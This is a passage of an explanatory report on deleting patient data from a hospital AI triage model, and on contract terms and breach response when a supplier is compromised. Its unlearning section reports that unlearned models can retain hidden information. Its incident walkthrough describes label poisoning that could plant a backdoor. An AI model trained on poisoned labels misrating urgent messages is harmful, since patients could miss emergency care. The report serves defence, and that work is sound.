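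Deleting a file usually removes only its index entry, and the contents stay on the drive until other data overwrites them. The NSA and its partners name three methods for erasing drives that an organisation will reuse or discard, and refer to NIST's SP 800-88 guidelines for choosing among them. Overwriting replaces the contents with other data, but it can miss spare areas on solid-state drives. Block erase resets all of the drive's memory cells at once. Cryptographic erase destroys the key to an encrypted drive, which takes seconds and leaves only unreadable data.

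None of these methods suits a supplier that has to delete one patient's data from a shared drive. The hospitals can instead encrypt each patient's messages with a separate key. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 50,000 patients take up only 1.6 megabytes. Destroying a patient's key makes every encrypted copy of that patient's messages unreadable, including copies the hospitals have forgotten. The method fails if somebody saved the key or a decrypted copy of the messages.

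Removing one record from a backup is difficult, and the backup would no longer match the hash used to check that it is intact. If the record is encrypted with the patient's own key, destroying that key is enough. Otherwise, the organisation lets the backup expire on a fixed date and keeps a list of deletions to repeat if anyone restores it. Backups of the key store should be kept only briefly, because restoring one would bring back the destroyed key. Logs should also expire on a fixed date.

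The hospital should obtain a statement from the supplier that names the systems, the deletion method, the date, the subcontractors and the day the last backup expires. It can then check that a request for the deleted record fails, or try to restore the record from a backup. Neither test can prove that nobody kept a private copy. Evidence that a key no longer exists is stronger if the key was only ever on the hospital's own server.

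### Why the model stays the same

Deleting a message doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, because the finished model no longer uses the file. The developer also can't simply subtract the message's effect from the weights, because every later training step started from weights that already included that effect.

#### Retraining

The reliable way to remove a record from a trained model is to retrain without it, starting from a version of the model that never saw it. For the hypothetical hospitals, this means repeating the fine-tuning, which takes 22 to 23 hours on protected hardware. They can handle several withdrawals in one run. The company that made the general model can't retrain for every request, because pre-training takes far longer.

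Retraining removes the record only if the old weights are also deleted, along with their backups, the compressed version at the host and any model built from them. Training the old model further on new data is no substitute. Barmina and colleagues found that another 30 billion tokens of training, mostly in a different language, only modestly reduced how often a model reproduced long passages from its original data.

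#### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) defines it. A simple version runs the training rule backwards on the unwanted record:

new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the error on that record)

This makes the model perform worse on the record, while ordinary training on other records is meant to preserve its other abilities. The process can take minutes instead of days.

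The difficulty is showing that it worked. A model may stop giving the expected answer and still hold the information:

- Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe knowledge that returns when somebody rephrases the question or asks indirectly.
- *Position* (2026) collects cases in which a little more fine-tuning, or merely compressing the weights, brought it back.
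- *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that the information could remain recoverable from a model's internal activity after the model had passed the usual output tests.
- *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) checked seven standard measures on three families of models, and found that they often overestimated success.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) offers some evidence that unlearning can remove knowledge rather than hide it. It compared unlearned models with retrained ones on multiple-choice questions and found no sign of hidden knowledge in its main experiments. This is the right comparison because a retrained model can also answer some of the questions from general knowledge. In one additional set-up, however, the unlearned models correctly answered every reworked version of 25% of the questions about supposedly forgotten material, compared with 6% for the retrained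 model.

Unlearning may be a useful stopgap until the model is retrained, but it is weak evidence that the data has been deleted, especially if someone has the weights and can fine-tune them.

### When a patient withdraws consent

Suppose the invented patient who wrote about chest pain and new tablets withdraws consent for her messages to be used in the model. Of her 12 messages, 11 are in the training set and one is in the test set. Her hospital keeps her medical record, which it needs for her care, and deletes the copies made for the model.

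| Where | What the hospitals do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals' own store | Destroy her key, remove her rows from the training and test files, and sign the new versions | A failed attempt to decrypt her messages |
| Labelling firm | Ask for deletion of her messages and labels | Signed statement, and a search for a phrase she used |
| Developer | Ask for deletion of nurses' corrections and debugging copies | The same |
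| Cloud trainer | Confirm that the 30-day copy has expired | Signed statement with the date |
| Hosting company | Ask for deletion of logs and stored text | Signed statement with the last backup's expiry date |
| Search software | Delete the embeddings of her messages | A search for her code that finds nothing |

That leaves the model. Before destroying her key, the hospitals test whether the model memorised her messages. They need comparison messages from patients whose data never entered training, and should have set these patients aside at random beforehand. Using patients who joined later would repeat the mistake in the early membership tests. Cooper and colleagues provide a suitable calculation:

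p = (1 + number of comparison messages that score at least as high) / (number of comparison messages + 1)

The score is the probability that the model assigns to the rest of a message, given its beginning. The comparison messages should be about as long as hers. With 999 of them, the smallest possible p is 1/1,000, which occurs only if her message scores higher than all of them. If the hospitals accept only that result, the chance of at least one false alarm across her 11 messages is about 1%. If they accept any p up to 1%, the chance is about 10%.

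In this example, one message ranks above all 999. It ends with a phone number that she included in every message and the masking software missed. The hospitals therefore start retraining the same day instead of waiting for the next quarterly run. If no message had stood out, waiting would have been reasonable, although a failed extraction doesn't prove that the model retains no data.

Repeating the full test plan on the new model might take a week. The old model stays in service until the tests are done, so that urgent messages still reach a nurse quickly. The developer and the host then delete the old weights. If the host can load them only with a key from the hospitals' server, the hospitals destroy that key too.

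They can now tell the patient when each supplier deleted her messages, when the last backup expires and how long the old model remained in use, but they can't promise that nobody copied its weights before then.

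## Dividing duties by contract and responding to a partner's breach

Only a law or a contract can oblige a supplier to search its backups for a patient's messages, delete them and confirm the deletion in writing. Data-protection law sets a minimum but leaves many details to the contract, including how quickly a supplier must report a break-in.

### Controllers and processors in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of the responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the invented hospitals were in the EU, they would be controllers and their five outside companies would be processors. The storage company would be a sub-processor because it works for the other suppliers.

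The three hospitals decided together to pool their messages, which probably makes them joint controllers. They have to agree which of them answers patients' requests and which reports breaches.

A company's role depends on what it does with the data, even if the contract says otherwise. If the developer used the hospitals' messages to improve a model for another client, it would become a controller for that purpose and need its own legal basis.

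Article 28 requires a written contract with every processor. The processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, needs permission to use sub-processors, must allow audits, and must delete or return the data when the work ends. It must impose the same data-protection duties on its sub-processors and is liable to the controller if they fail to meet them. The hospitals could therefore hold the labelling firm responsible for a failure at the storage company, with which they have no contract.

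### The 72-hour deadline

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers alteration and loss as well as disclosure. An intruder who changes the urgency label on a patient's message may therefore cause a reportable breach without copying anything.

A processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. The controller must then notify the data-protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk (Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* summarises the rule). If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them.

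The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. Under the Board's guidelines, the time limit for reporting the breach normally starts when the processor tells the controller. If the warning is vague, the controller can investigate briefly before the time limit starts. Weekends count towards the limit, and the controller can send missing details later.

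Notification delays add up along a chain of suppliers. Suppose the storage company has 48 hours to tell the labelling firm, and the firm has another 48 to tell the hospitals. The hospitals could then hear of a theft four days after its discovery, and their own 72-hour notification period would start only then. Contracts can shorten the delay by requiring subcontractors to notify the hospitals directly.

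A proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit reporting to higher-risk breaches. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data-protection regulators supported both changes in February 2026. The proposal was still in committee in late July, so organisations should keep planning for 72 hours. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity also requires many hospitals to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours.

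### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, though these duties do not apply yet. The article mentions data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality.

The EU postponed the AI Act's Article 15 requirements in a separate law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter; Article 15 is in section 2. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

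The invented hospitals' model could fall into either group. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone system, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* notes that medical devices belong to the product group. Software that guides treatment can count as a medical device. Until a lawyer settles the question, the hospitals should work towards the earlier date.

The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a duty to secure those models and their infrastructure. That duty would help the hospitals only if their developer's general-purpose model were powerful enough to qualify.

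### Health data in the United States

If the hospitals in this example were in the United States, the main law would be the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, a hospital is a covered entity, and a company that handles patient data on its behalf is a business associate, even if it only stores encrypted files and has no key. Each business associate needs a contract that limits how it may use the data.

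HIPAA's deadlines are much longer than the GDPR's. A supplier that is a business associate has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, and the hospital has up to 60 days after its own discovery to tell patients. Both must act without unreasonable delay, but a patient could wait up to 120 days. If the supplier legally acts as the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the supplier discovers the breach.

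A breach affecting 500 or more people also requires notice to the federal health department within the same 60 days, and one affecting more than 500 residents of a state requires notice to local media. The rules exempt properly encrypted data if the thief has no key, but that wouldn't cover messages that a stolen login opens in readable form.

HIPAA defines a breach as unauthorised acquisition, access, use or disclosure, so its notification rule fits theft better than tampering. A contract should cover tampering by defining an incident to include any unauthorised change to data, labels, model weights or settings.

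### Voluntary standards

| Document | Legal force for the invented hospitals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding in the EU | In force |
| AI Act, cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Binding in the EU | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| HIPAA | Binding in the US | In force |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Published |
| NIST's AI security profile | Voluntary | Preliminary draft |
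| NIST's AI control overlays | Voluntary | Concept paper and one outline |

The European standards organisation ETSI announced EN 304 223 on 14 January 2026. The standard sets minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, over the whole life of a system (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). Estonia's standards body lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it (EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). A supplier therefore shouldn't assume that following the standard means it complies with the AI Act.

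NIST's two documents are less advanced, and their names changed after an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST accepted comments on the preliminary draft of the security profile, the *Cyber AI Profile*, until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions on it in April and May. According to the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, the agency is still reviewing comments.

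The control overlays will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST plans five of them in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, for uses ranging from chat assistants to groups of AI agents. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which probably comes closest to the hospitals' urgency model. There is still no full draft.

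Official guidance on dividing the work after an AI incident is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response.

Organisations can make a voluntary standard binding on a supplier by specifying the edition and applicable provisions in the contract. They can do the same with the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* highlights several practices that would make good contract terms, including signed records of changes and storage that logs access and detects tampering.

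### How often suppliers are involved

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches of all kinds. Third parties were involved in 48% of them, up from 30% a year earlier. The share was 32% in healthcare and 61% in manufacturing. The data covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), so it predates the autumn 2026 attacks on AI companies.

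The 48% is based on Verizon's broad definition of third-party involvement, which includes flaws in a vendor's software, as Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports for the previous edition and SOCRadar's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) for the current one. A hospital breached because it failed to update a program could be counted even if none of its suppliers leaked anything. The figure is a share of breaches that happened, not an estimate of one supplier's chance of a breach in a year, so it can't replace the 3% assumed in the earlier arithmetic. It also excludes tampering without disclosure, because Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures.

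Suppliers were often slow to fix known weaknesses. Only 23% of third-party organisations fully corrected missing or poorly secured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Victims first found evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside organisation in 34% and heard from the attackers in 14%. These figures come from targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025, so they aren't typical of all breaches.

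Intruders stayed even longer, an average of 393 days, when they used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives secret access to a network and often hides on equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor. A company that keeps logs for the usual 90 days would have logs covering less than a quarter of that time. Mandiant warns that a victim who can't prove what an intruder reached may have to assume the worst and announce a larger theft than took place.

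Neither company reports AI systems separately. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who stole keys from online software suppliers and used them to enter customers' systems, much as happened in the Fireworks AI breach.

### Contract terms and the evidence for them

A term is worth little if the customer has no way to find out whether the supplier keeps to it. The invented hospitals could use these:

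| Subject | Term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The supplier uses the messages only for the named task and trains no other model on them | Records of every job that read the data |
| Subcontractors | The supplier names them all and gives 30 days' notice of a new one | The list matches the network addresses in the access logs |
| Retention | Every copy has an end date, including logs, test samples and debugging files | An attempt to retrieve an expired record fails |
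| Logs | The supplier records who opened or changed each record, and keeps the log for 15 months | A hospital employee opens a marked record, and the entry appears in the log |
| Notice | The supplier reports a suspected theft or change to all three hospitals within 24 hours | An unannounced drill on a Saturday |
| Audit | The hospitals may test the supplier's systems and see its auditors' full reports | The latest report, with proof that the supplier fixed the faults in it |
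| Deletion | The supplier deletes data by a named method and gives the date when the last backup expires | A signed statement, and a failed attempt to restore the data |

A contract can require both long log retention and quick deletion of prompts, because the two terms concern different records. An access log needs only the time, the account, the message code and the action, so the supplier can keep the log for 15 months and delete the message text after 30 days. The supplier should immediately send each log entry to storage outside its own control, because Mandiant reports that attackers clear logs to hide what they did.

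The 24-hour notice period should start when a supplier first suspects a breach, not when its investigation ends. This will produce false alarms, and suppliers may object. The hospitals can limit the disruption by accepting a short first message that states which accounts are involved, which data they could reach, when the problem may have started and whether it has stopped.

The term on permitted uses is the hardest to enforce. The supplier writes the job records, so a dishonest one could leave a job out. The hospitals can test another client's model for traces of their collection, but only if they find that model and get enough access to it.

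CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* recommends writing security practices into vendor contracts, enforcing multi-factor login and removing inactive accounts. The suppliers in Verizon's data were slow to fix problems, so each fix needs a deadline. A small hospital may not get all these terms from a large cloud company, which usually offers a standard contract. It can still choose what data to send, hold the encryption keys itself and use another supplier for the most sensitive work.

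### What audits and certificates cover

Suppliers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to include availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

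In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report is more useful because the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

The auditor checks samples. Suppose 400 people left a labelling firm in a year and the firm forgot to close eight of their accounts. An auditor who checks 25 of the 400 has this chance of finding at least one:

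1 − (375/400 × 374/399 × … × 368/393) ≈ 41%

So the firm could pass the test with eight open accounts. A customer reading the report should look for:

- the systems it covers, since a company can leave out its research machines;
- the subcontractors it excludes, which could include the storage company that holds the files;
- the controls that failed, which may appear even in a report with a favourable opinion;
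- the controls that the auditor assumes the customer operates;
- the end date, because the report covers nothing after it.

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has an organised system for managing information security within a stated scope. ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. Neither certifies that a particular dataset or model is safe.

All of these methods are good at detecting disorganised companies. An auditor can confirm that the labelling firm reviews its staff's accounts and requires a second person to approve changes. Auditors don't ordinarily check labels against the patient messages, search a model for backdoors or try to extract training text from it, so the hospitals still need their own intake checks and model tests.

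### Responding to a supplier's notice

Suppose the hypothetical hospitals have put version 1 of their model into service and retrain it every quarter. For the latest retraining, the labelling firm labelled two new batches of 20,000 messages in a data store that the hospitals run. Each labeller has a separate account. The retrained model, version 2, has been in service for five days.

At 10:00 on a Thursday, the firm emails all three hospitals. An outsider has been using one labeller's account for 40 days, a period that includes the labelling of both batches. The firm discovered this the evening before.

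#### The first hour

Someone calls the firm on the number in the contract, because a fake breach notice is a good way to trick a customer into clicking a link or sending out new keys. The firm confirms the intrusion. The hospitals record 10:00 as the time they became aware of it, so the 72-hour deadline is 10:00 on Sunday.

The person on duty then cancels every key and account the firm has, including those the firm considers safe, since labelling can wait a week. Nobody deletes anything yet.

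#### Hours 1 to 4

The hospitals copy the store's access logs and the version history of the label files to a location that the firm's accounts have never had access to. They ask the firm and its storage company to save their own logs and switch off automatic deletion. If the firm keeps logs for 40 days, the record of the intruder's first day will be deleted tonight.

Next, they replace every secret the intruder could have seen, including passwords that patients had typed into their messages. They also stop accepting the firm's signing key, since the intruder may have been able to sign files with it.

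By early afternoon the hospitals have to decide whether to keep using version 2 of the model. Nobody knows yet whether the intruder changed any labels, but suspect data went into that version and a missed emergency could kill someone. The hospitals switch back at once to version 1, which is ready to run and only slightly less accurate. If they had no earlier version, they would have had to stop using the model. The NCSC advises designers to work out in advance what would happen to the wider system if its machine-learning component stopped working as intended.

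#### The rest of the first day

Version 2 has already rated 5,000 messages, and a patient whose message was rated wrongly may still be waiting. The hospitals run the same messages through version 1, which takes about 42 minutes at half a second each. Version 1 rates 60 messages as urgent that version 2 did not. Most are probably ordinary disagreements between two models, but nurses read all 60 that afternoon and call any patient who needs help.

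#### Friday and Saturday

According to the access logs, the account opened 6,000 messages from 5,100 patients. A labeller's normal share of the two batches would have been about 3,100 messages. The hospitals can't reliably distinguish the real labeller's work from the intruder's in the logs, so they treat all 6,000 messages as stolen. If the first ten days of logs had been missing, they would have had to assume that the intruder read all 20,000 messages in the first batch.

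The label history shows that the account set 3,100 labels of its own and overwrote 60 set by other labellers, changing almost all of those 60 from "urgent" to "routine". This confirms that the intruder tampered with the data, but the extent of the damage is still unknown.

The intruder had no access to the model's weights. If the intruder had broken into the hosting company instead, the hospitals would have had to assume that the weights might contain copies of some of the messages, and test which ones an attacker could extract.

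#### Notification

On Saturday the hospitals send the authority a first report with the number of patients, the kinds of data, the likely consequences and the steps taken so far. They mark the figures as provisional, because waiting for exact numbers would risk missing the deadline and early counts are often wrong, as they were for Uber.

Even without names, many of the messages could identify a patient, so the hospitals decide that the risk is high and write to all 5,100 patients the following week. The letter explains what the intruder could read and when, what the hospitals have done, and whom to call. Under HIPAA, the hospitals would also have to tell the federal health department, because more than 500 people are affected.

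The firm gets new keys only after it has explained how the intruder got in and shown that it has closed the way in. Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks two days after the first warning. The hospitals here can wait longer because they run the store themselves and have already locked the firm out.

### Why tampering is harder to scope

The hospitals could work out the maximum extent of the theft within two days, because an intruder can copy only what the stolen account can open, and a complete access log lists it. The harm to each patient doesn't depend on what happened to the other messages.

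Tampering has no such limit, because a false label can affect any rating. The 3,160 suspect labels therefore put all 5,000 of version 2's ratings in doubt. The log is also less helpful, because labellers write labels as part of their job and a false label produces the same entry as a true one. The 60 overwritten labels stood out only because labellers don't normally change each other's work. An intruder who had altered only the account's own labels would have left nothing unusual in the history.

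A good test score would not rule out a backdoor, so rebuilding the model without the suspect data is safer. This is possible only if the hospitals kept the right records.

#### Versioned data

The hospitals store every version of the label files, and the training record lists the exact version that each model used, so they can tell within minutes that version 2 of the model used the suspect labels and version 1 did not. They restore the 60 overwritten labels from the previous version of the file. The other 3,100 labels have no earlier version, and nurses would need about 52 hours to redo them at a minute each, so the hospitals leave those messages out for now.

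If they had kept only the latest file, they would have lost the 60 original labels. They would also have had to rely on the developer to remember which data went into which model.

#### Saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during or after training. The developer made version 2 by training version 1 further on the new batches, so version 1 is a checkpoint from before the suspect data. The developer only has to repeat the further training, with 36,900 messages, which takes a little over four hours at the speed of the original training run.

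If the developer had instead mixed the new messages with the old ones and started again from the general model, the false labels might have influenced every checkpoint from that run. Repeating the whole run would take about 27 hours. The new model must pass through the full test plan before it replaces version 1, and this testing takes longer than either kind of training.

A checkpoint is clean only if it predates the intrusion, and investigators often find that an intrusion began earlier than they first thought. In half of Mandiant's espionage cases, the intruder had been inside for at least 122 days. If the labelling firm later found that its intruder had arrived that early, some of the labels behind version 1 could be false too. The hospitals should keep more than one old checkpoint, and the signed data from each batch, so that they can start again from the general model.

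Keeping old checkpoints conflicts with deleting patients' data. Version 1's weights may still contain memorised messages from a patient who later withdrew consent, and unlearning is too unreliable to solve this. The hospitals could keep each checkpoint for a fixed period, such as 15 months to match the access logs, encrypted with their own key. If a patient withdrew, they would destroy every checkpoint trained on that patient's messages as soon as a retrained model had passed its tests. They would then have fewer clean versions to return to after the next break-in, so they would have to rely more on rebuilding from the remaining data.
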